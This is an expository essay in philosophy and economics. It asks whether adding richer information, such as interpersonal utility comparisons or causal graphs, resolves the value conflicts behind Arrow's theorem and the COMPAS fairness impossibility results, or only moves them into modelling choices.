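# Whether richer information settles value disagreements or moves them into modelling choices

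## What impossibility theorems assume about information

In the theory of collective and fair decisions, an impossibility theorem proves that no decision rule can meet every condition on a list, although each condition looks reasonable on its own. The most famous one concerns voting, and a more recent one concerns the risk scores that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. A common reply to both is that the conditions conflict because too little information is used. A voting rule uses only rankings, so a ballot looks the same whether the voter stands to lose his home or an hour of his time. A fairness test uses only counts of right and wrong predictions, which don't show why two groups differ. On this view, the conditions might stop conflicting if the missing facts were added.

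A standing doubt about this reply is that richer information may only move disagreements about values into modelling choices, meaning the decisions about scale, variables and causal structure that come before any calculation. To compare one person's loss with another's, somebody has to choose a common scale, and to explain a gap between groups, somebody has to draw a diagram of causes. People may disagree about these choices for the same reasons that they disagreed about the original decision. Any assessment of this doubt has to start with the informational basis of each theorem, which is the set of facts that a decision rule may use.

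### Rankings only

Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found that majority preferences can run in a circle. Suppose three people rank three options from best to worst. Person 1 ranks them x, y, z; person 2 ranks them y, z, x; and person 3 ranks them z, x, y. Persons 1 and 3 prefer x to y, persons 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and persons 2 and 3 prefer z to x. If they vote on the options in pairs, each option loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no overall winner.

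Majority voting might simply be a bad method, with a better one still to find. The American economist Kenneth Arrow ended that hope. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, started from the two ways in which a capitalist democracy makes social choices, voting and the market. His theorem covers every procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, there are five conditions:

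- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the group ranking covers all pairs of options and contains no circles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y, whatever they think of z.
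- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting in pairs meets every condition except ordering. Most familiar voting methods fail independence instead. The Borda count, for example, gives an option points according to its place on each ballot. In an example from the encyclopedia with fifteen voters and four options, z beats x by 52 points to 51. When one voter reorders her ballot but keeps x above z, x beats z by 52 to 51, even though no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

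Arrow's theorem concerns rules whose only input is people's rankings of the options, a limit he imposed on purpose. He wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", in line with a consensus that Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), traces to the economist Lionel Robbins and the logical positivism that influenced him. Sen also points out that Arrow's conditions imply a restriction he did not assume, which is that the rule must ignore what the options are like and consider only who is for and who is against them. The rule therefore cannot take inequality into account, because it can use neither people's utilities nor a description of their incomes. Suppose three people are dividing a cake and each wants a bigger slice. A plan to trim the poorest person's slice and share the gain between the other two wins by two votes to one, and the votes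 would be the same if the plan took from the richest person instead.

### Utility numbers and invariance conditions

Sen's 1970 remedy changes the input to utility numbers. A social welfare functional takes the utility uᵢ(x) of each person i in each option x and returns a ranking of the options. Arrow's five conditions carry over almost word for word.

Numbers bring a problem of their own, since they contain more than anybody believes. If someone's utility is 10 in x and 5 in y, nobody has to think her twice as well off in x; another set of numbers might express the same facts, much as inches and centimetres express the same length. Sen therefore adds an invariance condition. One first lists the transformations that change the numbers without changing the information, and then requires the rule to give the same answer before and after any of them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal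 comparisons of well-being*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy state the main cases in formulas:

- Ordinal utility without comparisons between people: uᵢ becomes φᵢ(uᵢ), where each person has an increasing function φᵢ of his or her own. This is Arrow's case.
- Cardinal utility without comparisons: uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0. Each person has a separate unit and a separate zero, as with temperature scales.
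- Comparable levels: uᵢ becomes φ(uᵢ), with one increasing function φ for everybody. Statements such as "Ann is worse off in x than Bob is in y" survive.
- Comparable differences: uᵢ becomes a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with a > 0. The unit is common and the zeros are separate, so "Ann gains more than Bob loses" survives.
- Full comparability: uᵢ becomes a·uᵢ + b, with a > 0. Unit and zero are both common, and both kinds of statement survive.

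A longer list of transformations leaves less information in the numbers and can exclude more rules, because a rule has to give the same answer under all of them. For example, suppose option x gives two people utilities of 2 and 9, and option y gives them 4 and 5. The utilitarian rule, which adds up utilities, favours x by 11 to 9. The maximin rule, which compares the worst-off person in each option, favours y by 4 to 2. If only differences are comparable, adding 10 to both of the first person's utilities is allowed, which gives (12, 9) for x and (14, 5) for y. The utilitarian rule still favours x, by 21 to 19, but maximin now favours x too, by 9 to 5, so the invariance condition excludes maximin. If only levels are comparable, changing the original 9 to 6 is allowed, because the four numbers stay in the same order. Maximin still favours y, but the utilitarian rule now favours y too, by 9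 to 8, so the condition excludes the utilitarian rule.

Cardinal utility measures strength of preference, but it does not by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Sen proved this in 1970, and Blackorby and Bossert give the algebra. Under independence, a rule that ranks x and y may use only each person's utilities for those two options. Cardinal utilities carry the same information after they are multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, and this rescaling can turn any two unequal utilities into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying utilities of 1 and 9 by 1/8 and adding 31/8 gives 4 and 5. A gap of eight and a gap of one therefore count as the same information, and only the order remains. As Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, comparing the sizes of one person's gains requires at least three options,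 and independence allows only two at a time.

Comparing utility between people breaks the deadlock, and Sen stresses that comparing levels is enough. The table shows which rules can meet Arrow's conditions on each basis. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which person has which utility. Continuity means that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking. Strong Pareto counts a gain to one person as an improvement if nobody loses. Separability means that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Minimal equity means that the better-off of two people does not always get his way. Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If the worst-off fare equally well under two options, it compares the next worst-off, and so on up.

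| Informational basis | Conditions added to Arrow's | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparisons | none | none |
| Cardinal, no comparisons | none | none |
| Comparable levels | anonymity, continuity | positional rules, which judge an option by the utility of whoever holds one fixed place from bottom to top; maximin is one |
| Comparable levels | anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability | leximin |
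| Comparable differences | none | weighted sums of utilities |
| Comparable differences | anonymity | the plain utilitarian sum |
| Full comparability | anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability | leximin or the utilitarian sum (ties apart) |

The results that use separability hold for three or more people.

### How far the basis decides the rule

The choice of what information to use largely determines the ethical rule. Suppose two officials accept all of Arrow's conditions and agree that everyone counts alike. One believes that we can tell who is worse off than whom, but not whose gain is larger, so she cannot be a utilitarian. The other believes that we can compare gains but not who is worse off, so she cannot give priority to the worst-off, because on her view there is no fact about who they are. They will recommend different policies, yet neither has offered an argument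 about how much a gain to a poor person should count. They disagree about what can be compared, and whether that is a question of fact is itself disputed.

Which rules survive depends on the other conditions as well as the informational basis. Comparable levels also allow maximax, which judges an option by its best-off person, and the equity condition is needed to rule it out. Under full comparability both the utilitarian sum and leximin survive, so the classic dispute about distribution remains. Sen remarks that theorists who want to single out one rule keep adding conditions until only one is left, stopping just short of an impossibility. The results in the table are therefore narrow partly because of the conditions theorists chose to add.

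Even so, the information can rule out ethical views that no added condition mentions. Roberts gives an example under full comparability, which he observes economists tend to consider a rich informational basis. In a society of two, suppose someone judges the utilities (10, 10) exactly as good as (8, 14). Halving all the numbers and adding 5 turns the pair into (10, 10) and (9, 12). Doubling them and subtracting 10 turns it into (10, 10) and (6, 18). Both steps have the form a·uᵢ + b, so they count as changes of notation, and the judgement must still hold after them. Anyone who ranks (10, 10) equal to (8, 14) must therefore also rank it equal to (9, 12) and (6, 18). A rule that does so gives the worse-off person two thirds of the weight and the better-off person one third, making the weighted total 10 in every case.

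A sensible person might accept a small inequality for the sake of a larger total but reject a large one. Near equality, they may think a loss of 2 to one person is justified by a gain of 4 to the other, yet reject a loss of 4 for a gain of 8 when it leaves the two at 6 and 18. Under full comparability, however, attitudes to small inequalities fix attitudes to large ones. The rule also cannot treat a society in misery differently from one in luxury, since adding the same constant to everybody's utility does not change the ranking. Utilitarians and followers of maximin will not object, as neither wants to vary the weight of inequality with its size. Anyone in between needs more information, such as a meaningful zero. A common zero as well as a common unit, where uᵢ may only become a·uᵢ, allows prioritarian rules, which add up utilities after a transformation that makes gains to the worse-off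 count for more. Roberts thinks that a rich choice of attitudes to inequality requires even more, namely an independent yardstick for utility. He also notes that information may be restricted because finer comparisons are meaningless, or because they are meaningful but unavailable, in which case one can try to estimate them with some conjecture.

The same holds for values other than welfare. Suppose an official wants to weigh freedom from coercion alongside utility. Roberts drops the Pareto principle, keeps a milder requirement that the ranking respond in the right direction to utilities, and finds that how freedom can count still depends on what utility information is available. If there is an independent yardstick for utility, the official can give each option a score for freedom and add it to the sum of utilities. Under full comparability the official can't use such a score, and freedom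 can affect only the weights on different people's utilities. If only utility levels are comparable, the official could judge coercive societies by their worst-off member and free ones by the person in the middle. If only utility differences are comparable, the official can't combine freedom and utility at all.

Another of Roberts's results concerns the information contained in utility numbers. Suppose that in a move from y to x, person 1 gains more than person 2 loses, and person 2 loses more than person 3. A utilitarian should make the move if the gain is 10 and the losses are 4 and 3, but not if the gain is 5 and the losses are the same. The three differences have the same order in both cases, so their order cannot settle the question. A further option z can settle it if person 2 would be better off in z than in y by exactly the amount that person 3 loses. The sum of the two losses then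 equals the difference in person 2's utility between z and x, which can be compared with person 1's gain. Utility numbers contain many such comparisons with other options, even when the rule uses only the numbers for x and y. Roberts proves that if independence excludes those comparisons too, the only rule left adds up the utilities of two people and gives everyone else no weight. Escaping Arrow's theorem through comparable differences therefore relies on some information about supposedly irrelevant options, which Roberts thinks few people have noticed.

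### The fairness theorem

The theorem about risk scores grew out of a public argument over COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sells to predict reoffending. The American news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing in both groups, because about the same share of people with that rating went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why the two findings occur together.

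Four quantities matter. The base rate p is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk one. These are all ratios of the same four counts (reoffenders and non-reoffenders, rated high or low), and a line of algebra links them:

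FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates will differ. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend and 400 of them are rated high-risk. Those 400 make up 80 per cent of all high-risk ratings, so another 100 people are wrongly rated high-risk. That is 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 0.20. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.2, 200 reoffend, 160 of them are rated high-risk, and another 40 people are wrongly rated high-risk. That is 40 of the 800 non-reoffenders, or 0.05. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups and the score identifies the same share of reoffenders, but non-reoffenders in the first group are four times as likely to be rated high-risk. In the Florida data behind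 the COMPAS dispute, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With a gap like that, no threshold can equalise all three rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that three in ten people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. The other two are that average scores are the same in both groups among reoffenders, and also among non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is approximately true. The result applies whether a machine or a judge assigns the scores.

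The fairness theorems use as little information as Arrow's, though they leave out different things. Chouldechova treats each fairness criterion as a constraint on the table of four counts, which contains nothing about where the base rates come from. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest. One group may have a higher rate because its members offend more, or because the police arrest them more often for the same conduct, and the counts could be identical in both cases. More facts about individuals would help in principle, since perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility, but no court is close to that. Causal information would also add to what the theorems use, but it works differently from the information Sen adds. The identity is arithmetic and holds whatever anyone learns about causes, so causal knowledge can at most give a reason to care about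 one criterion more than another, or to replace the criteria.

Such knowledge is usually written down as a causal graph, a diagram in which each point stands for a variable and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The influence is direct, relative to the diagram, if changing the first variable would still change the second when all the others in the diagram are held fixed. In the standard version, following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A chain of arrows that all point the same way is a causal route, and one variable can affect another along several routes at once. For a risk score, a route might run from race to neighbourhood, then to the intensity of policing, to recorded arrests, and finally to the score. Two variables can also move together without either influencing the other, because a third has arrows to both.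 For example, heavy policing can raise both a person's past arrests and the chance of a new one. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, and usually a stronger one than including it, because it sets the direct influence at exactly zero.

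## The argument that richer information only moves the disagreement

The relocation argument holds that richer information only moves a disagreement about values into modelling choices. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. A rule that uses the richer information gives no result until somebody fixes a common scale, a causal graph or a normalization, which is a procedure for rescaling each person's scores so that they can be added.
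2. The evidence leaves this choice underdetermined, because several candidates fit it equally well.
3. Some of these candidates lead to different verdicts.
4. What selects among them is a value judgement, and the original parties differ about it.
5. The parties are no better off arguing there than where they began.

Lionel Robbins, whose doubts about comparing people's satisfaction shaped Arrow's starting point, asked in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) how anyone could compare the satisfaction A gets from an income of £1,000 with the satisfaction B gets from £2,000. Suppose a government wants to maximise total satisfaction and is considering moving £100 from B to A. Suppose also that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10 per cent rise is worth the same to a person at any income. A then gains 0.095 and B loses 0.051, but nobody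 can compare these figures without saying how A's units relate to B's. The transfer raises the total if A and B have the same capacity for satisfaction, but lowers it if B's capacity is more than 1.86 times A's.

Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. If B belongs to the higher caste and A to the lower, B's loss becomes 0.51 and the transfer is a mistake. Robbins thought nobody could prove the visitor wrong. A man with such views presumably opposed the transfer before anyone mentioned a scale, so the first four premises seem to hold, and the dispute has moved to the choice of scale.

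Now suppose that B has £20,000. The loss of £100 is 0.005 on A's scale, or 0.05 if B has ten times A's capacity, which is still less than A's gain of 0.095. If the visitor accepts the logarithm and wants the larger total, he has to support this transfer. He and an egalitarian still disagree about the scale, and that disagreement still decides what happens when B has £2,000, but they agree on transfers like this one. The first four premises can therefore be true while the fifth is false. Those four show that richer information moves a disagreement, but the claim that it *only* moves the disagreement depends entirely on the fifth.

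### Where the argument comes from

Robbins attacked a popular argument for redistribution. It held that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound must be worth less to the rich than to the poor, and moving it from rich to poor must raise total satisfaction if production doesn't suffer. Robbins accepted the first claim about a single person, but rejected using it to compare different people. If two observers disagree about which of two goods A prefers at given prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A or B gets more satisfaction, asking A and B won't settle it, because both may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction either. He concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative". Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he thought they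 could defend this as convenient or as an ultimate value, but not as a scientific finding.

In the same chapter, Robbins contrasts disputes about means, which science can often settle, with disputes about ends, which it never can. Scarantino points out in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that Robbins separated comparisons of satisfaction from value judgements, such as the judgement that policy ought to increase total satisfaction. Someone who accepts a common scale for satisfaction can still deny that the total is what matters. On this account, comparisons do not settle the original question about ends, and they add another question that science cannot answer.

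Yet Robbins did not think that economists should give up comparisons. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, where he called his attitude to politics a provisional utilitarianism. He wrote that the assumption of equal capacity comes from outside economics and that its justification is "more ethical than scientific", but that economists should make it and work out what follows. At the start of the reply, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins described the practical implications of his difference with Harrod as "very slender". He mainly wanted economists to state their assumptions openly.

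Arrow went further and wrote that comparing different people's utility has no meaning. The rest of his sentence, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that measuring a single person's utility has no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons either. On that view the relocation argument fails, because people cannot move a moral dispute into a statement that has no content. The economist Murray Rothbard made a similar objection to Robbins in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He argued that "equal capacity for satisfaction" has no meaning, even as an ethical assumption, without a unit of satisfaction, and that no such unit exists. The relocation argument therefore needs a view closer to Robbins's than to Arrow's, in which comparisons mean enough for people to disagree about them but the evidence is too thin to end the disagreement.

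In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, the philosopher Lily Hu makes a related charge about causal methods. She argues that the law is always looking for a way around moral dispute, and that it turned first to neoclassical economics and then to the statistical study of causes. She describes two experts who estimate the effect of race on sentencing. One compares only defendants with the same record of parole violations, on the ground that parole violators and non-violators are different classes of people, whatever their race. The other replies that race influences the record itself, so holding the record fixed distorts the estimate. Hu thinks that such a disagreement about method often simply is a disagreement about race, which the court sees only as tables and significance levels.

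That clearly states the first four premises, but Hu rejects the fifth. She holds that both the assumptions and the finished estimate can describe the world more or less accurately. She urges people who want racial justice to fight over the statistics, because doing so could win them the authority that the methods carry.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

The word "arbitrary", applied to the choice of scale or graph, covers at least four situations, and most of them give little support to the argument that richer information only moves the disagreement. Robbins used the word in 1938, when he wrote of an "arbitrary element" in statements about social welfare.

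Some arbitrary choices are mere conventions, in the sense that no verdict depends on them. On Roberts's account of full comparability, the zero of the scale is a convention of this kind. One analyst can put it at destitution and another at average comfort, and both will recommend the same policies. Robbins also called the assumption of equal capacity conventional, but it is not a convention in this sense, because whether the £100 transfer is recommended can depend on it.

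In other cases people call an assumption arbitrary because nobody yet knows whether it is true. Hu reports a dispute over police records in which one side argued that biased stops distort any estimate of racial bias in the use of force. The other side replied that two distortions might cancel out. Officers might stop black people for more trivial reasons, which would make the average stop less dangerous, and they might also see more threat in the black people they stop. Whether the two effects cancel is a question of fact, and the answer could change the verdict. The records alone may never settle it, but better observation could narrow the range of plausible answers.

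Some choices also matter even though there is no reason to prefer one option over another. Suppose a hardship fund needs an income limit, and £199 and £201 a week would serve its purpose equally well. A household on £200 a week would get help only under the higher limit. The parties to a moral dispute have nothing to argue about here, and they could fairly toss a coin.

That leaves value judgements on which people differ and for which they can give reasons. Sen asks what an interpersonal comparison should compare. An exploited labourer may have learned to want little and to enjoy what he has, so he may score fairly well on satisfaction but badly on what he is able to do with his life. Sen prefers the second measure because getting used to deprivation doesn't remove it. A defender of the first could answer that officials should not overrule a man's own view of his life. No measurement will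 decide between these positions, but there are arguments for both, and people sometimes change their minds on hearing them. *Remarks on the Foundations of Welfare Economics* (2021) treats interpersonal comparisons in general as judgements open to objective reasoning.

The fourth premise of the relocation argument is true only of contested value judgements like the one about the labourer, and calling those "arbitrary" wrongly suggests that there is nothing left to discuss. The argument can look stronger than it is when someone uses conventions and missing data as examples of a modeller's freedom, calls it all arbitrary, and concludes that only politics remains. Real modelling choices often mix questions of fact with value judgements. The sentencing experts, for example, may disagree about how race affects parole records as well as about which effects count as discrimination.

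### Whether rankings are a neutral starting point

The best-known general reply comes from Sen, who observes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that every method of social choice uses some information and ignores the rest. Leaving out comparisons is therefore also a choice, and it affects who gets what.

Most journal reviews of Robbins's book were hostile, according to Scarantino, but by 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, two economists whom Robbins had influenced, were building a "New Welfare Economics" without comparisons of welfare between people. Sen describes its one basic test of improvement, the Pareto comparison, which a change passes only if some people gain and nobody loses. The £100 transfer fails that test whether B has £2,000 or £20 million. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen says that economists avoid a difficult philosophical issue by making no comparisons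 between people, but that they can then draw no interesting conclusions about inequality.

Arrow's framework also excludes outcomes that many people would think fair. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking uses Sen's example of A and B dividing a cake. The options are 99 per cent for A, an even split, and 99 per cent for B, and each person wants as much as possible. Suppose a rule ranks the even split above 99 per cent for A. It then follows B's preference over A's. Independence requires it to do so whenever they disagree about that pair in the same way, and a step in one proof of Arrow's theorem extends this to every pair on which they disagree. The rule must therefore rank 99 per cent for B above the even split. By the same reasoning, a rule that ranks the even split above 99 per cent for B must rank 99 per cent for A above the even split. The even split can therefore never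 come first, even though none of Arrow's conditions explicitly forbids equal shares.

The independence condition has ethical effects, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking essay illustrates with the judgement of Solomon. Two women claim a child. The real mother would rather lose the child to her rival than see it cut in two, while the rival would rather see it cut in two than lose it. Solomon uses what each woman thinks of killing the child to decide which of them should have it, which independence forbids. The same pattern of rankings could arise between a nature lover and a sports enthusiast choosing whether to leave a reserve alone, build a swimming pool in it or build a tennis court in it. In that case the rankings would have no bearing on who is fit to decide, but a rule that uses only the pattern of rankings has to treat both cases alike.

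This defeats one use of the relocation argument, the inference that decision-makers should keep to rankings because scales depend on values. But the first four premises survive, and they also apply to Arrow's conditions. A theory of social choice gives no result until somebody picks the conditions, no observation shows which ones are right, and people pick them partly for reasons of value. A sceptic could fairly say that the dispute was in the modelling choices from the start.

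But if every informational basis depends on a contested judgement, the sceptic can't treat the contested judgement in the choice of scale as a reason to prefer a poorer basis. The same is true of causal graphs, since an analyst who refuses to draw one and reports the raw sentencing gap between two groups as the amount of discrimination has assumed that no difference between the groups could justify any of the gap.

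Someone who prefers rankings still has a good answer, based on Robbins's point about tests. Observers can check a ranking by asking people or watching them, so the value judgement lies outside the data, in the decision to ignore everything else, which anyone can see and object to. A comparison of satisfactions puts the value judgement into the numbers. This is a serious reason for caution about comparisons, but it assumes that some places for a value judgement are better than others. That assumption contradicts the fifth premise, because moving a value judgement to a better place would be a gain.

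### What would count as a gain

Moving the disagreement could help by leaving fewer things in dispute. A single figure for how A's capacity compares with B's might be used for income tax, pensions and fuel subsidies, which the parties would otherwise have argued about separately. But the number of disputes can also increase. Even the £100 transfer involves the relative capacities, the logarithm and the judgement that a larger total is better, and each can be challenged.

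A disputed quantity can also come to affect fewer decisions. When B has £2,000, the verdict changes if B's capacity is more than 1.86 times A's. When B has £20,000, it changes only if the ratio is above 19. The visitor's figure of ten is just as objectionable as before, but it no longer affects the decision about the richer man. The dispute's importance depends on how many verdicts change across the range of values the parties hold.

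Robbins cared most about the visibility of value assumptions. In the preface to the second edition of his *Essay*, he wrote that totals such as national income depend on conventional assumptions, and that he had no objection to computing them as long as economists were fully conscious of this. Moving a disagreement into modelling choices can easily make the assumptions harder to see. A judge who would notice an open claim about race and punishment may not notice the same claim when it determines which variables an expert holds fixed. This is much of Hu's complaint about how courts use statistics.

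The last measure is how far the remaining disagreement responds to evidence. No survey can establish whether B ought to give up £100. Researchers could, however, investigate whether officials record parole violations more often for black people than for white people who behave in the same way, and the answer might bring the two sentencing experts closer to agreement. Disagreement about the ratio of capacities responds little to evidence if Robbins was right that no observation bears on it.

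A move may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An official index can replace a dozen disputes with one number but hide the judgement behind it from nearly everyone it affects. How to weigh the simplicity against the concealment is partly a question of values, and an administrator with many cases to process may answer it differently from the people whose cases are being decided. To establish the fifth premise for a particular dispute, a critic would have to show that the move brings no improvement on any of the four measures, or that its losses cancel its gains.

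## Whether comparisons of well-being between people are facts or value judgements

Robbins's visitor says that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. According to the relocation argument, this is a value judgement that no evidence can refute, because the evidence fits more than one common scale of well-being and a contested value judgement then selects one. If there are facts about how one person's well-being compares with another's, the visitor may be mistaken.

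### What choices reveal

Suppose Ann ranks an orange above a banana and a banana above an apple. Any three numbers in that order describe her ranking. Now suppose she is also indifferent between a banana for certain and a coin toss between the orange and the apple. If she values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, the banana's value must be exactly halfway between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a utility scale of this kind, and that those choices fix the relative sizes of all the gaps on it.

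Ann's choices still don't fix the unit or the zero of her scale. The numbers 0, 0.5 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 0, 500 and 1,000, or 300, 350 and 400, since each set ranks every lottery in the same way. If Bob makes the same choices, an analyst can give him the first set and Ann the second, which makes Ann's gain from swapping an apple for an orange a thousand times as large as his. The analyst could also do the reverse. Observing more choices doesn't help, because each one compares a person's options only on that person's own scale. Even if Ann gives Bob her orange, she shows only how much she wants him to have it. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, concludes that choices alone, however many are observed, leave comparisons between people underdetermined.

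### Comparisons as facts about minds

Observers can also use people's smiles, groans and descriptions of their feelings, along with recordings of heartbeats or brain activity. List imagines an instrument, far better than any that exists, that gives a higher reading for any one person whenever a change brings that person a larger gain in utility. Suppose a new medicine produces a reading of 20 for Ann and 10 for Bob. To conclude that Ann gains more, we must assume that equal gains produce equal readings in both people. A doubter can instead multiply all Bob's utilities by ten and suppose that his body shows his feelings only a tenth as strongly. This account fits every choice and every reading as well as the ordinary assumption does.

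The economist John Harsanyi thought that stories like the doubter's were bad science. In a 1955 article that List quotes, he argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant way that others can observe, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". People use much the same reasoning when they believe in other minds. Nobody can observe another person's pain, but assuming that similar bodies in similar conditions feel similar things explains a great deal, and adding a hidden multiplier explains nothing more. The same objection applies to the visitor. Unless he can point to an observable difference that would account for a tenfold capacity, he has no more reason to believe his caste has it than to believe left-handed people do.

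A sceptic can answer that science has no reason to assume either sameness or difference where no observation bears on the question. List's reply depends on the difference between underdetermined and indeterminate claims. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence fits both it and a rival. It is indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes one of them correct. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whose work List draws on, held that even physical theories are underdetermined by everything anyone could observe, and few people conclude that physicists choose between theories on moral grounds. Quine also thought that translation was indeterminate, so that no fact settles whether a speaker's word for a passing rabbit means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Translators still manage because they follow long-standing conventions and prefer simple schemes. List thinks that people can compare utilities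 in the same way, even if no fact lies behind the comparison, and that simplicity is a non-arbitrary reason for choosing the ordinary scheme.

For people who are alike in every observable way, the evidence therefore underdetermines the scale for comparing their well-being only in the way that it also underdetermines theories in physics. Simplicity then determines which scale to use, and people who disagree about taxes can still agree on which scale is simplest.

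Harsanyi's argument is weaker for people who differ, as people in real disputes usually do. He thought that differences in taste and temperament have causes such as upbringing, and that the same causes would affect anyone in much the same way, so enough psychology could in principle put everyone's well-being on one scale. Research can test much of this, but different measures of well-being can also conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob both move to a new city. Ann says her life has improved a great deal and Bob says his has improved a little, but recordings through the day show a bigger improvement in Bob's mood. Better instruments would not settle who gained more until someone decided whether well-being means a person's own judgement of her life or how she feels from hour to hour.

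### Comparisons as ethical judgements

List describes another way to fix a scale, which needs no instruments. Someone picks two situations, such as severe deprivation and having plenty, and stipulates that each is as good for one person as for any other. Statistical rescaling of people's scores rests on a similar idea. People's preferences about gambles then place their lives on a scale from 0 (deprivation) to 1 (plenty). If Ann is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of plenty and a 40 per cent chance of deprivation, she is at 0.6. If Bob would need a 70 per cent chance of plenty, he is at 0.7 and counts as better off than Ann.

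List calls the stipulation normative, and people might contest it. Bob may need the higher chance only because he is cautious, and it would be odd if caution alone made him better off. A wheelchair user could object that what counts as plenty for others is not plenty for her. List allows the two situations to vary from person to person, but then somebody has to decide which situations count as equally deprived, and people's choices between lotteries can't settle that.

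Daniel Hausman drew a more radical conclusion in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). As List reports his view, people's utility can be compared if utility means only getting what one prefers. A person who gets their first preference is at 1, the maximum for anyone, and a person who gets their last is at 0. Suppose Ann wants only a warm room and a pot of tea, while Bob wants an opera house named after him. If each gets a warm room and a pot of tea, Ann is at 1 and Bob is somewhere near 0. A utilitarian using this measure would have to treat Bob as much worse off than Ann. Hausman accepts that such comparisons are factual claims about preference satisfaction, but denies that they have the moral relevance that utilitarian welfare economics needs.

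The economist Peter Hammond holds that a comparison between people expresses an ethical preference for some personal characteristics over others. On this view, saying that Ann is better off than Bob means judging it better for a person to have Ann's characteristics and circumstances than Bob's. This resembles an extended preference, which is a preference between being one person in one situation and another person in another, except that the judge asks which would be better, not which she would like for herself. Hammond's view gives comparisons a clear meaning without relying on hidden quantities of feeling. It also requires consistency, since a judge who ranks Ann above Bob when she sets taxes cannot reverse the ranking when she sets pensions.

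The drawback is that the value judgement becomes part of the definition. The judge can't explain why Ann's situation is preferable by saying that Ann is better off in it, because that just repeats the preference. Richer information of this kind would only add more ethics, as the relocation argument implies.

Sen distinguishes descriptive comparisons, which are claims about who has more of something, such as pleasure or the ability to get about, from prescriptive ones, which are recommendations about whom to favour. This distinction suggests that comparisons of well-being are not always value judgements. A doctor may think that a drunk driver is worse off than the pedestrian he hit, but that the pedestrian should still have the first ambulance. Her two views are consistent, which they would not be if "worse off" meant "first in line for help".

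A descriptive comparison still has to specify what it compares. Sen's exploited labourer may be more satisfied than his neighbour but able to do less, and researchers could check fairly directly what each of them is able to do. Which of the two measures matters is a value judgement, but once the visitor has said that he means satisfaction, he still needs evidence for his tenfold figure.

### Money-metric utility and its benchmark

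Some economists try to compare people's well-being without measuring feelings. One method, money-metric utility, expresses a person's well-being as a sum of money. The analyst chooses a benchmark situation, such as a list of prices or a state of health. She then finds the income that would leave the person as well off in that situation as he is now, according to his own preferences. That income is his score, which she can compare with other people's scores.

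Suppose Ann and Bob have the same chronic illness. Ann would give up half her income to be healthy, however large it was, and Bob would give up a tenth of his. The table gives their scores under two benchmarks, first with their current incomes and then in two variations where they each have £20,000.

| Actual situation | Benchmark | Ann's score | Bob's score | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
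| Both ill; Ann has £30,000, Bob £20,000 | full health | £15,000 | £18,000 | Ann |
| Both ill; Ann has £30,000, Bob £20,000 | illness | £30,000 | £20,000 | Bob |
| Both healthy; £20,000 each | full health | £20,000 | £20,000 | neither |
| Both healthy; £20,000 each | illness | £40,000 | about £22,200 | Bob |
| Both ill; £20,000 each | full health | £10,000 | £18,000 | Ann |
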